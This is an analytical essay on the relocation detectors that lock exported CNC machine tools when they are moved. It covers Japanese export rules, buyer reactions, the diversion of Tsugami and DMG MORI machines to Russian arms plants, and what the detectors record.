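American and European export law appears to have no published rule offering an easier licence or permission for stock sales in return for fitting a relocation detector, though licensing officers could still ask for one in a particular case. CISTEC told METI in 2015 that Japanese builders already carried a much heavier burden than their American and European competitors in looking after exported machines. CISTEC was lobbying and named no foreign rules, but its complaint is consistent with the absence of such a rule abroad. Some Western machines have the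 technology anyway, since it is used by Haas, which is American, and DMG MORI, which has large factories in Germany.

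## Have buyers and sellers accepted the lock?

Builders that fit the lock when no rule requires it presumably believe that their customers will accept it. Some customers may prefer a machine with a lock, as some drivers prefer a car with an alarm. Others may dislike the lock but buy the machine anyway. The rest may not know about the lock until they move the machine and it won't start.

Sales figures alone can't distinguish customers who prefer the lock from those who tolerate it or have never heard of it. A customer who prefers the lock should be willing to pay something for it. A customer who tolerates it should have known about it before buying, and the purchase is stronger evidence of acceptance if a similar machine without a lock was available. A customer who has never heard of the lock hasn't accepted it and may object later.

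### What sellers expected

Mazak expected some resistance. Brian Papke, president of its US company, announced the policy at a company conference in Kentucky in early December, apparently in 2007. American Machinist reported that he said some potential customers might be reluctant to buy machines with the detector, but that Mazak thought fitting it was the right thing to do. According to Vernyi, Papke also acknowledged that Mazak might lose some business, or that some buyers might feel the lock hurt their machines' resale value, but said such feedback wouldn't change the company's mind.

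At best, Papke was predicting that most customers would put up with the lock, and he didn't claim that any had asked for it. Mazak doesn't seem to have published anything since on whether it lost orders because of the lock. The company made no exceptions, so nobody could pay more for a new Mazak without the detector. This made it easier to refuse an important customer who wanted an exemption, but it also meant that customers had no choice that would have shown how much they minded the lock.

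Vernyi thought the decision would probably benefit Mazak in the long run, as other companies followed. He didn't explain why, but one reason is that a builder loses few customers over a lock if its competitors have one too.

Some of Citizen's customers probably didn't notice the lock on their machines, since even the trade press knew little about the device at the time. American Machinist called Mazak's lock the first designed to prevent breaches of US and Japanese export rules, although Citizen had by then been fitting one to every new machine for about nine months. Vernyi, the magazine's editor, credited Citizen instead a few months later.

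### What sellers complained about

Other Japanese builders wanted to use the device less. In February 2015, CISTEC asked METI to exempt seven Asian markets from the stock-sale condition, citing a survey of its materials-processing committee.

One answer was that small lathes with the device would lose their cost competitiveness entirely. The letter gives no prices, but a sensor, its installation and later service calls probably cost about as much on a small machine as on a large one. If they came to ¥300,000, for example, they would add 6 percent to the price of a ¥5 million lathe and 0.6 percent to that of a ¥50 million machining centre.

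Citizen's experience suggests that this answer was too strong as a general claim. Citizen, which specialises in small lathes that cut parts from metal bar, had made the device standard eight years earlier and stayed in the market. But it could spread the development cost over everything it sold, and it already had distributors to handle the passwords. A builder that needed the device on only a few lathes a year for dealers' stock might well have found it too expensive.

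Another answer concerned labour, since only certain people may enter the password and a company without a local service network had to send someone from Japan. For a small lathe in Vietnam, flights and two or three days of a technician's time could cost more than the sensor. The customer would also have to wait for the technician, which is awkward for a dealer who keeps stock in order to deliver quickly.

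Members also complained that a uniform requirement burdened conscientious local dealers because others kept breaking their written promises.

None of these answers is evidence that customers objected to the lock in principle. But if a modest extra cost really did make small lathes uncompetitive, their buyers weren't willing to pay for the lock, which counts against the idea that they preferred it. CISTEC was lobbying, and it didn't tell METI how many companies had answered or how many sales they had lost.

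Sellers also judged the device by what they gained from it. CISTEC accepted the condition for China and India, where it made new sales possible, and opposed it in markets where builders had to pay for the device to keep sales they already had. METI doesn't seem to have published a reply. By 2021 CISTEC and JMTBA were asking METI to reward builders that fitted the device, which suggests that much of the industry had become used to it.

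### Owners who found out by moving a machine

The best-known complaint from a buyer appeared in January 2014 on Practical Machinist, a forum for the metalworking trade. A machine-shop owner had discovered that GPS and motion sensors would shut down his Mori Seiki NV5000 mill, which he had fully paid for, if he moved it. Restarting it would require a code from the manufacturer, which could take a month to get. Boing Boing's *High-end CNC machines can't be moved without manufacturers' permission* (2014) brought the complaint to a wider audience.

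Boing Boing's writer objected that shops now needed permission to rearrange their own machines to suit each job. He also claimed that manufacturers had turned the lock into a business opportunity by using it to help repossess machines from customers who fell behind on their leases. In *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products*, Moody described the lock as an extension to physical property of digital rights management (DRM), the software locks that publishers use to control copies of films, music and games. He warned that cheap GPS would let companies erode owners' rights over many other products.

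In *High end CNC machines lock down when moved*, an electronics forum thread started by tesla500 (2014), one member said the owner hadn't known that he would need a code. This is the clearest example of a buyer who didn't know about the lock, but it is one second-hand account. The number of machines involved is also uncertain. Boing Boing mentioned a single mill, but a commenter in a later thread on its forum, *North Korea owes its nukes to the amazing, flexible CNC mill*, described a company with eight machining centres that faced a month's wait.

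The length of the wait matters more than the lock. Suppose a machine earns a shop ¥100,000 each working day. Haas says it typically reviews a customer's photographs within one business day, so a wait that long would cost the owner about ¥100,000. A month's wait, or about 20 working days, would cost the owner in the complaint about ¥2 million on one machine and ¥16 million on eight.

### The replies

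Readers argued about the article in a forum thread of the same title. One replied that the lock served export control, since governments want to enforce their embargoes, and that the month's delay came from a contract with a poor service company. A representative of the manufacturer had quickly offered on Practical Machinist to sort it out if the owner called. That is a good answer to this owner, but a weaker one for owners in general, because most don't have a complaint that thousands of people are reading. A shop can normally replace a bad repair contractor, but with a locked machine it depends on the manufacturer and whoever it authorises.

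The person whose tweet had prompted the article also replied in the same thread and called it sensationalist. He saw no evidence that DMG Mori Seiki, as the company was then called, used the lock to make money. He argued that the company didn't finance the machines, and that a lock that trips only when a machine moves does little against a customer who has stopped paying but leaves the machine in place. He was right about that, although the lock could stop the same customer from quietly selling a leased machine. Neither he nor Boing Boing's writer pointed to a documented case.

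He added that the company put the lock only on machines from Japan and Germany, not on those it built in the United States for American customers. DMG MORI now says every machine has a GPS-based device. If he was right in 2014, the company has since extended the lock to customers who could once avoid it, and presumably expected to lose few of them.

His main argument was that if the company used the lock to push its customers around, it would lose market share almost at once to competitors such as Makino, Okuma, Fanuc, Brother, Citizen and Tornos. But all of these except Tornos, which is Swiss, are Japanese. Citizen already had a lock on all its new machines, and so did Mazak, which he mentioned along with Haas as a builder that was catching up. Haas now has its own motion sensor. So a customer who left DMG Mori Seiki could easily have bought another machine that locks.

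Many critics also blamed the wrong government. Moody thought the lock seemed to be a US requirement, and several forum users attributed it to ITAR, the American rules on arms exports. The published conditions that mention the device are Japanese, and builders such as Citizen and Mazak adopted it before METI offered them anything in return. Owners who think the law requires the lock may be angrier at the government and more forgiving towards the manufacturer, so their remarks don't reliably show how they would react if they knew the manufacturer had chosen it.

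### Would anyone want the lock?

Some commenters argued that the lock helps the owner. In the Boing Boing thread, a person who had repaired such machines for 20 years wrote that locks were becoming common because a moved machine needs full recalibration. If the owner skips this, the machine can crash into itself, and the owner then blames the manufacturer and expects the warranty to cover the damage. A commenter on Moody's article wrote that without the lock, a shop might unknowingly keep making parts slightly out of tolerance.

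This argument comes closest to a case for preferring the lock, but it mostly concerns the manufacturer's repair bills. Another commenter pointed out that a warning message would tell the owner to have the machine checked without stopping work. Shops also differ in how careful they need to be. One user in the Boing Boing thread wrote that his firm had changed premises twice and was always rearranging its machines, which it moved on giant forklifts, and that the only damage had been a cracked coolant tank.

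The warranty explanation may also describe a different kind of lock. According to one commenter on Moody's article, manufacturers would disable the lock on most of the machines he had dealt with if the owner gave up the service contract and signed a statement that the warranty was void. A manufacturer that only wants to avoid paying for damage can do that. Disabling an export lock on request would defeat its purpose, because the next owner could ship the machine anywhere.

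Nobody in these discussions reported choosing a machine because it had a lock. The more favourable comments describe conditions under which owners would tolerate one. A member of the electronics forum thought the lock wouldn't be a major problem if owners could reactivate the machine for free by phone or online and had some time for local moves, but he still suspected that manufacturers would use it to raise money. Haas's procedure comes fairly close to what he wanted, with a phone app and a code that disables the sensor for five days. Komatsu lists no fee for its password.

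Other people evidently live with such restrictions. One participant in the Boing Boing thread, who worked for a subsidiary of a large maker of measuring machines, wrote that his company couldn't move the dozens of machines in its laboratory without help. The Mazak customer who posted as dicer asked how the lock worked and didn't complain about it. But he wrote after the purchase and didn't mention whether the firm had known about the lock beforehand or had considered another brand.

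At the other extreme, a member in Poland wrote that he would hand the machines back and buy from someone who didn't impose "dumb regulations". He had never heard of such a lock in the European Union, although a friend of his had about a dozen very precise machines. The friend's machines may have had no lock, or they may have had one that nobody had noticed, since a motion lock has no noticeable effect until the machine is moved.

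These are anecdotes, mostly from people using pseudonyms. Owners with a grievance are more likely to post than others, and several of the angriest participants were electronics enthusiasts who may never have bought a machining centre. The posts show what bothers people about the lock, mainly delay, dependence on one company and the risk of a worthless machine if that company closes, but not how many customers feel this way.

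### Second-hand machines

Papke's worry about resale value can in principle be tested. Second-hand buyers have to identify themselves to the manufacturer and get a code, so some should want a discount for the trouble and the risk. For example, the commenter who described the eight machining centres expected the manufacturer to ignore a hobbyist's request.

Locked machines reach the second-hand market. KD Machinery, a US dealer, has listed several Mazak machining centres built in 2010 and 2011, alongside machines from Haas, Okuma, Mori Seiki and others. Mazak had been fitting detectors to all new machines since about January 2008, so these should have them. At least one dealer therefore thought them worth offering, but the listings don't show how long they took to sell or whether they were priced differently from similar machines without a lock.

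Because Mazak changed all its machines at about the same time, a researcher could usefully compare the prices of the same model built in 2007 and in 2008, after allowing for age and hours of use. If buyers cared about the lock, the price should drop by more than a year's wear would explain. The financial crisis complicates the years around the change, but the two groups would now be almost equally old, so age should have little effect. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

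The lack of a visible discount would not prove that buyers accept the lock. They might not mind it, or they might not know that the 2008 machine has one. A dealer could also arrange the code as part of the sale and cover the cost himself, so the buyer wouldn't notice the trouble.

### Record orders

Japanese builders are receiving near-record orders. JMTBA's *The Current Condition of the Japanese Machine Tool Industry* (2026) put orders in July 2026 at ¥193.09 billion, up 50.4 percent from a year earlier and the third-highest monthly total on record. RTTNews' *Japan Machine Tool Orders Rise 42.5%* (2026) reported a 42.5 percent year-on-year rise for October 2026. However, its preliminary growth figures for domestic and foreign orders are both higher than its figure for the total, which is impossible, so only the general direction is reliable.

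Most of these orders come from foreign customers, whose share reached a record 77.6 percent in January 2026, according to Seisanzai Japan's *Japan machine tool orders top JPY 145.5 billion in January* (2026). Seisanzai Japan also reported that foreign orders came to ¥107.8 billion in October 2025, just above the previous peak of March 2018. Both peaks came long after Citizen and Mazak had made the lock standard.

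China is the largest single market in these figures. M Report's *Japan Machine Tool Orders Jump 28% in March 2026 to Record High* (2026) lists orders of ¥51.35 billion from China that month, ¥39.27 billion from the United States and ¥11.66 billion from India. Chinese buyers placed about two thirds of all orders from Asia, even though METI does not allow Chinese dealers to stock a controlled machine without a detector.

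These figures show that the lock hasn't driven large numbers of foreign customers away from Japanese builders, but they show little else. JMTBA counts orders for all kinds of machine tools, and its figures don't separate controlled machines from the rest or machines with a detector from those without. A Chinese factory that orders a simple lathe below METI's accuracy limits may get one with no lock.

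Orders also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the lock. Seisanzai Japan attributed North America's strong October orders to large purchases by the aerospace and car industries. In March 2026, orders from India rose 48.1 percent on the previous month while orders from Thailand fell 38.6 percent. METI's detector condition for dealers' stock covered both countries, so it can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. If the lock cost Japanese builders 2 or 3 percent of their sales, the loss wouldn't be visible in figures that vary this much.

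### Buying without an alternative

Even sales figures for locked machines alone would be hard to interpret, because customers may dislike the lock but have no good alternative. Suppose a Japanese machining centre is worth ¥10 million more to a shop than the next best machine, after allowing for the difference in price. The shop will buy it as long as it expects the lock to cost less than ¥10 million in delays, paperwork and lost resale value. It would therefore make the same purchase whether it expected the lock to cost almost nothing or ¥9 million.

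If the next best machine were worth only ¥200,000 less to the buyer, the same purchase would be much stronger evidence that the buyer hardly minds the lock. Continued sales are therefore better evidence of acceptance for products with close rivals than for products that few companies can make. The lock matters most for the latter, because governments control the most precise machines and fewer builders can supply them. Many of the rivals are in Europe or the United States, where exporters of such machines also need licences, so a buyer who switches to avoid the lock may still have to sign papers about use and resale.

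Many companies make small lathes and customers can easily compare prices, so if buyers strongly disliked the lock, builders should have noticed it there first. CISTEC's members reported trouble with small lathes, but they blamed the cost of the device. Their answer is a prediction from sellers who wanted the rule changed, and it doesn't separate customers who objected to the lock from those who just wanted a cheaper lathe.

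Competition from builders without a lock has also been shrinking. Besides Haas and DMG MORI, builders in Taiwan can now get the technology from research institutes there. *移機檢知系統功能規格* (2024), a Taiwanese specification for relocation detectors, describes two versions and lists contacts at the institutes that supply them. One version uses a sensor with backup power and locks the machine after it moves more than a set distance, much as the Japanese devices do. The specification doesn't show how many builders have adopted either version.

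The other version uses software and needs no sensor. Between three and six months after delivery, the control displays a QR code. The customer scans it with a phone and fills in a form on the manufacturer's website, which checks the phone's location and provides an unlock number. A service technician or a trusted company must then enter the number on the machine, because a customer could otherwise photograph the code and scan the picture at an approved address. If nobody enters the number within seven days, the machine locks.

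An owner who never moves a Japanese machine might never discover its motion lock, in which case his purchase would not show whether he accepts it. Every owner of a machine with the Taiwanese software finds out within about six months of delivery. Small Taiwanese lathes and machining centres also compete directly with many similar machines. If Taiwanese builders adopt the software widely, their repeat orders would be better evidence of what customers will tolerate than Japan's record sales are.

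## Has the lock kept machines out of prohibited factories?

Since the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Russian arms industry has been the best place for outsiders to check whether the lock keeps diverted machines out of prohibited factories. Japan restricted exports of CNC machines to Russia on 18 March 2022, Taiwan tightened its rules in January 2023 and South Korea did so that April, according to *War Machine* (2024), a study by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Russia had imported as much as 90 percent of its machine tools in the mid-2010s, so its weapons plants had a strong reason to keep buying through other countries.

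### What Ukraine found in Russian plants

Ukraine's military intelligence service runs an open database of foreign equipment in Russian weapons plants. *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025), by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, counted nearly 1,400 Western machines at more than 160 plants. It estimated that over 80 percent had probably arrived before the invasion, based on the dates of videos, leasing contracts and Russian procurement documents. A 2017 video, for example, shows Japanese Okuma lathes and machining centres at the arms maker Kalashnikov. The intelligence service has also listed over 260 machines and other items at Russia's largest tank factory, which acquired the vast majority of them before the war, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's largest tank manufacturer uses hundreds of units of foreign equipment* (2025).

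The machines that arrived before the invasion mostly don't show whether the lock works. A plant that bought a lathe openly in 2017 and left it where the maker's technician installed it would never have triggered the detector. StateWatch wrote that many sellers assumed their Russian customers would make car parts or household appliances. A customer that made weapons instead didn't have to move the machine, which kept running after Russia became a prohibited destination.

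Only machines that arrived after the wartime bans could have got past a lock in violation of them. An estimated "over 80%" of the 1,400 machines arrived earlier, which leaves fewer than 280. Nobody has published how many of those had a detector, and the number could be anywhere from zero to most of them.

Defence Intelligence of Ukraine added 66 items and 15 plants to the database in a single update in April 2026 (*DIU expands list of foreign equipment fueling russia's military-industrial complex*). By the end of that month the database listed 1,635 machines from 444 makers at 218 plants, according to Business & Human Rights Centre's *Ukrainian Govt exposes foreign technology fuelling Russia's war*. Applying the same 20 percent to that total gives about 330 later arrivals, but the new entries may have a different mix of dates.

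Neither figure is an estimate of how many machines Russia obtained after the invasion, because investigators find only the machines that appear in sources such as television reports and contracts. Russia imported more than 15,000 CNC machines worth $1.42 billion between January 2021 and July 2023, according to a report cited by the Business & Human Rights Centre. That total covers all makers and includes about 14 months before the invasion, but 280 still looks like a small sample by comparison, and one that overrepresents factories that get publicity.

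### The Tsugami lathes

The clearest case of wartime diversion involves Tsugami, a Japanese builder of precision lathes. Russia imported $2–3 million of its machines a year in 2020 and 2021, over $50 million in 2023 and over $60 million in 2024, according to StateWatch's *"Lost" Machines* (2025). *Yen don't stink*, by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, gives $2.5 million for 2021 and $62 million for 2024, a 25-fold rise. Tsugami probably gained some of this business because other foreign builders had left Russia, so the rise doesn't measure the growth of smuggling as a whole.

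Before Japan's restrictions of March 2022, the Japanese trading company Kanematsu KGK sent 74 percent of the Tsugami machines imported by AMG, a Moscow distributor. By the end of 2023, more than 80 percent came from ELE Technology, a Chinese reseller, and Amegino, a company in the United Arab Emirates. C4ADS found that ELE had registered its website seven weeks after the invasion. ELE shipped $49 million of lathes and parts in 2024 before the United States sanctioned it that October.

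In August 2025 Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said METI had found that more than 300 Tsugami machines had gone missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies, and that investigators had traced about 30 of them to Russia. Kyiv Independent's *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (2025) reported that Japan had ordered Tsugami to end its contracts with the companies involved. Tsugami also had to stop supporting machines already running in Russia, since they "cannot be remotely disabled". METI doesn't seem to have published the finding itself, so the details rest on Vlasiuk's account.

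The missing 300 are probably only part of the trade. Russia paid an average of about $95,000 each for the 15,000 CNC machines mentioned above. At that price, $62 million would buy about 650 lathes, and even at twice the price it would buy more than 300 in one year. Some of the money went on parts, so the true number is lower, but parts would have to make up most of the spending to bring it down to 30.

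The Kyiv Independent didn't report whether the missing lathes had detectors. Vlasiuk's remark about remote disabling doesn't answer the question, because an ordinary detector works inside the machine and doesn't let the maker switch it off from Japan. But some of the lathes were running in Russia, so either they had no detector, someone unlocked them, or the lock didn't work. METI also began its investigation after a warning from Ukraine, although Tsugami should have been the first to know if 300 locked lathes had led to requests for unlock codes from the wrong places.

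### How machines got past the lock, or around it

Nobody has sorted the 280 later arrivals by cause, but the published cases show several ways a machine can reach a prohibited plant. In most of them, the lock had no chance to work.

The simplest way around the lock is to buy an old machine, since one built before its maker adopted the detector can be moved without locking. Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* shows a Tsugami machine from 2001 that ELE had offered for sale. C4ADS also found a busy second-hand trade in South Korean machines. Between the invasion and November 2023, the Hong Kong company Silver Technology sent 259 shipments of DN Solutions machines to a Moscow distributor and its affiliates, and 242 of them contained used machines. From about late October 2022, almost all the machines it sent were used, probably because it could no longer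 get new ones.

Age probably explains much less of the Tsugami trade. C4ADS described ELE as a reseller of used machines, but its Russian trade data didn't specify whether the Tsugami lathes were new. The Insider found that only 4 of 206 shipments in the 2024 records were marked as used. Shippers can mislabel machines on customs forms, but at least 100 more of these shipments would have to have been used for them to be the majority. Most of these lathes were therefore new enough to have a detector if Tsugami had chosen to fit one.

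Builders have also left the device off some new machines. DMG MORI is the most useful example, because StateWatch found more of its machines in the Ukrainian database than any other builder's, and the company was one of the first to use a detector. DMG MORI (2024) wrote in a letter to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that it started in 2006 with machines built in Japan and has fitted the device to machines from all its factories, including those in Europe, only since 2023. Some German machines may have had it earlier, as one of the company's defenders online believed in 2014. But a machine shipped from a European factory before 2023 could easily have lacked it, so the company's place at the top of the list is weak evidence against the lock.

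DMG MORI also had its own factory in Ulyanovsk, Russia. In autumn 2023 an internal investigation found that former employees had sold 122 machines built there without the management's knowledge. The factory had stopped work after the invasion, so these machines were probably too old for the 2023 extension to cover. Grothe (2024), in *Machines from German company apparently still traded in Russia*, reported for the German broadcaster MDR that three companies had bought almost all of them and resold them to Russian customers. He also described a conformity certificate from January 2024 in which a Russian supplier named the Ulyanovsk plant as the maker of CNC machines, but the certificate doesn't show whether anyone sold those machines.

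The Russian state took over the plant in February 2024. According to StateWatch, the plant has since resumed work for the arms industry and shown copies of two DMG MORI models at a trade fair. Locks on exported machines don't help when a government takes over the factory that makes them.

A universal detector might have caught the apparent diversion of a used German machine to Russia. In June 2023 a Turkish company, Mertege, imported a used Hermle five-axis machining centre from a German manufacturer of packaging machines. A week later a related Turkish company, Jacbac, exported a five-axis machine of about the same weight. Turkish records list its destination as Kazakhstan, but on 7 July a Moscow company imported a five-axis Hermle machine from Jacbac.

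C4ADS suspected, but couldn't prove, that this was one machine. If so, its declared value rose from about $135,000 on arrival in Turkey to $155,000 on departure and $673,000 in Russia. A fivefold rise leaves far more money to pay people along the way than the 25 percent extra in Vernyi's hypothetical example, and a builder deciding how strong to make a lock should plan for the larger figure.

C4ADS's account of the Hermle case mentions no lock. A detector that met METI's standard would have locked the machine when it was first moved, from the packaging company's floor. But Turkey wasn't a prohibited destination, so the builder might well have unlocked it there for a buyer whose papers were in order. The machine would have locked again in Moscow, and the builder would then have had its first clear reason to refuse.

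### Machines outside the Japanese rules

METI's conditions on detectors apply only to machines precise enough to be on its control list, but the bans on sales to Russia cover many more machines. The EU restricts most, if not all, CNC machines bound for Russia, according to C4ADS, whereas shared international control lists use detailed technical limits. An exporter might therefore ship an ordinary CNC lathe from Japan to a Chinese dealer with no detector and no individual licence, even though selling the same lathe to Russia is banned. The published accounts don't show how many of the Tsugami lathes fell below the limits.

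Japanese builders also make machines abroad. To test this route, StateWatch's journalists posed as managers of a Russian company that made radar components. A Chinese distributor, Suzhou Wugan, first told them that nobody could supply Tsugami equipment to Russia, then immediately discussed how to deliver it safely. Later it said it couldn't get machines from Japan but could send any model made by Tsugami's Chinese subsidiary. It sent a catalogue and asked for no information about the buyer.

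About half of the roughly 200,000 Tsugami lathes worldwide are in China, and Tsugami made over 60 percent of its sales there in 2023, according to figures StateWatch took from the Financial Times. METI licenses exports from Japan, so its rule on dealers' stock would not normally cover a lathe that a Chinese factory builds and sells to a Chinese dealer. METI told The Insider that it knew Tsugami made machines in China and that it gave such companies information to help them apply strict export controls. Giving information is a weaker control than the licence conditions METI can impose on machines leaving Japan.

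The test purchase also shows a risk in relying on dealers. A builder that gets a request for an unlock code may rely on the dealer's word, because the dealer usually knows the customer better. Suzhou Wugan was ready to sell to a customer that it believed to be a Russian defence supplier, so a builder could not have trusted its word. Nobody has published a case in which a dealer obtained an unlock code for a machine in Russia, but dealers would have no reason to publicise one. This risk makes DMG MORI's requirement that a named employee visit the site look more sensible, despite its cost.

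### Japanese and German controls in Chinese machines

A Russian plant can also get much of what it wants without buying a Japanese or German machine. Many Chinese and Taiwanese builders buy CNC controls from Fanuc in Japan or Siemens in Germany and install them in their own machines, which they can then sell as Chinese or Taiwanese products.

In *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia*, Steblivskyi and Liemienov traced machines sold by Promoil, a Russian distributor under US sanctions. Promoil sold them under the brands SOLEX and STANZA, which appear almost nowhere outside Russian-language websites. By comparing the machines in customers' promotional videos with manufacturers' pictures, they identified the real builders as Neway and Taikan in China and Akira Seiki in Taiwan. Most of the machines had Fanuc controls, and two had Siemens controls. Siemens replied that it had delivered no sanctioned goods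 to Russia and had no direct business with the maker of the Taikan machines, but that goods might sometimes arrive without its knowledge.

A relocation detector is part of the machine, so it depends on a builder that wants to enforce the rule. A Japanese builder's detector has no effect on a Chinese Neway lathe with a Fanuc control. Fanuc and Siemens could in principle require a lock from every company that buys their controls, but they would have to persuade Chinese builders to accept it, and those builders have customers in Russia.

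Suppliers tried to impose this restriction by contract before the war, and it failed. A European company sold control units and software for six-axis machines to Shenyang Machine Tools, a large Chinese builder, on condition that Shenyang didn't re-export them to sanctioned countries. *New Information on Shenyang Machine Tool Company's Illicit Sales to North Korea* (Albright and Faragasso, 2025) reports that European officials later gathered evidence that at least two of the machines had gone to North Korea in 2015. The Chinese government refused to help with the prosecution. Its own report concluded that three machines had gone to a small tulip trader in a town on the North Korean border, who paid in cash, and it accepted him as the end user.

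This case can be read as an argument for locks, since a lock can work without a cooperative government. A supplier that had to approve each machine's location could have asked why a tulip trader needed three six-axis machines. But the evidence indicated that some Shenyang officials knew where the machines were going, so a lock under Shenyang's control would have been useless. The European supplier would have had to hold the code.

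Even if every Japanese machine had locked on arrival in Russia, some of the plants would have bought Chinese ones instead, which also limits what an effective lock could achieve. According to RBC-Ukraine, Ukraine's intelligence service said that Western machines became harder to get in 2024 and that Russia instead bought more Chinese machines with German and Japanese controls. China supplied 80–90 percent of Russia's machine-tool imports in 2023 and 2024, according to the Ukrainian study covered in Business & Human Rights Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector*.

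Such a switch would still have put them at a disadvantage. C4ADS cites experts, quoted in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, who thought that China had generally not become an alternative source of the most advanced machines. The Insider likewise judged that Tsugami's lathes outperform most Chinese rivals. A plant using a less accurate machine may spoil more parts or be unable to make some at all, so a lock could slow weapons production even if it never stopped it.

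### Did any lock hold?

No builder, ministry or investigator appears to have published a case of a relocation detector stopping a diverted machine from working in a prohibited factory. Nobody appears to have published a confirmed case of a detector failing or being defeated there either.

In its 2021 request to METI, the industry argued that the lock reduces risk because nobody can use a locked machine for weapons work. It gave no figures on how many machines had stayed locked. A few real cases would have helped the request more than this general argument did. The builders may have left them out to protect customer confidentiality, or they may have had none.

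Ukraine's database can't fill the gap, because it lists machines that Russian plants use and so leaves out the cases where the lock worked. A locked lathe in a dealer's warehouse near Moscow won't appear in a television report about drone production. A machine in a Russian factory doesn't prove that the lock failed either, since its detector might have been properly released in 2019, when the sale was legal.

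DMG MORI's letter contains the best published hint that the lock has an effect. The company refuses to deliver a machine if the customer won't have the device, and in its 2023 financial year it lost orders worth about ¥8 billion as a result, or 160 machines if each sold for ¥50 million. Some of those customers may have planned to resell to someone they couldn't name, in which case the lock prevented a diversion before the machine left the factory. Others may have been honest companies that didn't want to need the maker's permission to move a machine. DMG MORI didn't say which countries were involved, why the customers refused or what they bought instead.

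The company wrote the letter to defend itself against press reports, so it had an incentive to stress the sacrifice. Three weeks later DMG MORI (2024) conceded that it couldn't rule out that third parties had obtained its machines or parts and delivered them illegally to Russia. It said it now checks customers when it provides service and parts, as well as at sale.

Withdrawing service works more slowly than a lock, but it may have had some effect even on machines without a detector. Kalashnikov reported difficulties with supplying, maintaining and servicing its equipment in 2022, when it began to expand its own production of machine tools. Japan's order to Tsugami relies on the same pressure. Losing service would matter more for a machine with a detector, because one hard knock could lock it for good, whereas a machine without one can keep cutting until a part wears out that its owner can't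 replace.

Other builders could say more than they have. The Business & Human Rights Centre asked 425 companies about their equipment in the Ukrainian database, and 40 replied. Citizen, Mazak and Haas have equipment in the database, but none of them replied. Their machines may well have been built before the companies began fitting relocation detectors, and the companies could easily have said so.

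### The figures that would answer the question

Three figures from builders would go a long way:

- how many machines with a detector they have delivered, by country and year
- how many detectors have tripped, and how many of those trips followed a move that nobody had announced
- how many times they refused to supply a code, and where the machine was at the time

None of the builders publishes any of these, and neither METI nor JMTBA appears to publish a total. Builders should already have much of the information, because every unlock code starts with a request. The industry can also compile counts, as it did with old assurance letters when it asked METI to reduce paperwork.

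The number of refusals would still have to be compared with the number of machines that got through, and investigators could supply part of that second figure. Where a video or contract in the Ukrainian database shows a serial number, the builder could look up whether that machine had a detector, whether anyone had asked for a code and who had approved it. If a builder had refused 50 codes after suspicious moves, and investigators had found 10 of its machines fitted with the lock running in prohibited plants, the lock would have stopped at most 50 of the 60 known attempts. The true share would be lower if some refusals involved harmless owners who never sent their papers, or if more machines were running undetected.

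Counting refusals also misses smugglers who see the plaque and buy something else. A researcher could estimate that effect using DMG MORI's machines, because from 2006 until 2023 the company fitted the device to those built in Japan, while at least some of its European machines went without. The test would be to compare the Japanese-built share of the DMG MORI machines that reached Russia through other countries after the invasion with the Japanese-built share of the company's machines in those countries. If the share were much lower among the diverted machines, the lock would be a plausible reason. The comparison would have to adjust for price, type, age and the greater distance from Japan, and it would need production records that only DMG MORI has.

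Ukraine's government already recommends that builders do more than fit motion sensors. It wants them to check on end users with GPS trackers, inspect machines on site, and shut equipment down remotely after a violation. With trackers and remote shutdown, a builder could have acted against the 30 Tsugami lathes in Russia without waiting for anyone to call. The builder would also know where all its honest customers keep their machines, and could shut those down too.

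## What does the lock reveal about its owner, and to whom?

An ordinary relocation detector sends nothing to the machine's maker, which learns of a move only when somebody asks for a code to unlock it. An owner can secretly ship the machine to another continent but can't run it there without asking for that code. Boing Boing therefore went too far in claiming that owners can't move such machines without the manufacturer's "knowledge and consent", a claim Moody repeated.

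### What the detector records

The fullest public account of how a detector works is a patent application that Yamazaki Mazak first filed in Japan in June 2006. *Displacement Detector and Machine Having Displacement Detector* (Mizukado, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2008) describes a machine fitted with a gyro sensor, which measures rotation, and a small processor with its own battery. The processor starts when the machine loses power. It adds up every turn about the vertical axis and records the furthest angle reached in each direction. If the gap between the two angles exceeds a set limit, the processor marks the machine as moved and switches off. With a limit of 30 degrees, for example, if riggers turn the machine 20 degrees to the left and later set it down 15 degrees to the right of its original position, the gap is 35 degrees and the machine counts as moved.

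When someone switches the machine on again, the processor sends the control only one fact, whether the machine was moved. It then shuts down, so the detector in this design is off whenever the machine is working and can't record running hours or anything about the cutting. It also stops measuring once the machine has passed the limit, so it doesn't record the rest of the journey. The inventors also claimed a version that stores a history of the angles, but those angles don't give the machine's location. This design doesn't need an outside connection, though Mazak may have built its product differently.

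A GPS reading might be taken only when the maker releases the lock, which would make GPS less intrusive than it sounds. *Electronic Equipment, and Restriction Removal Method* (Nakamachi, Kimura and colleagues, 2011) describes a system for Mori Seiki, now DMG MORI, that uses a GPS dongle and a PC. The PC fetches the machine's planned position from the supplier's server. In a Chinese version of the same patent, *Electric equipment, and restriction removal method* (Nishimura, Ono and colleagues), the PC checks that the dongle's reading falls within a set range of that position before continuing. This fits the procedure on DMG MORI's export-control page, where an employee takes a reading on site. The company would have little reason to send anyone if its machines reported their own coordinates.

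The hardware lock in the 2024 Taiwanese specification collects more. Its sensor can record 30 days of the machine's acceleration, tilt and altitude. Altitude can show a move to another floor, which GPS may miss. Cutting shakes the machine, so a detailed enough record of acceleration would also show roughly when it was cutting. The specification gives no sampling rate, so the log may be too coarse for this.

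The Taiwanese machine doesn't appear to send out its log automatically. To release the lock, a technician connects a laptop to the control and the internet. A reviewer at the manufacturer then takes over the laptop remotely, checks its position on a map and the distance the machine has moved, unlocks the machine and stores the new position. The manufacturer could presumably read the log during that session.

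### What the maker learns from a request

When someone requests an unlock code, the maker learns that a particular machine has locked, usually because it was moved. The maker can use the serial number to look up the model and the original buyer, and the caller's name may show that the machine has changed hands. It also learns where the machine is now, as reliably as its own check allows. If it sends an employee, its records will show who went. The maker doesn't necessarily learn when the move happened, since a locked machine can sit in a warehouse for a year before anyone calls.

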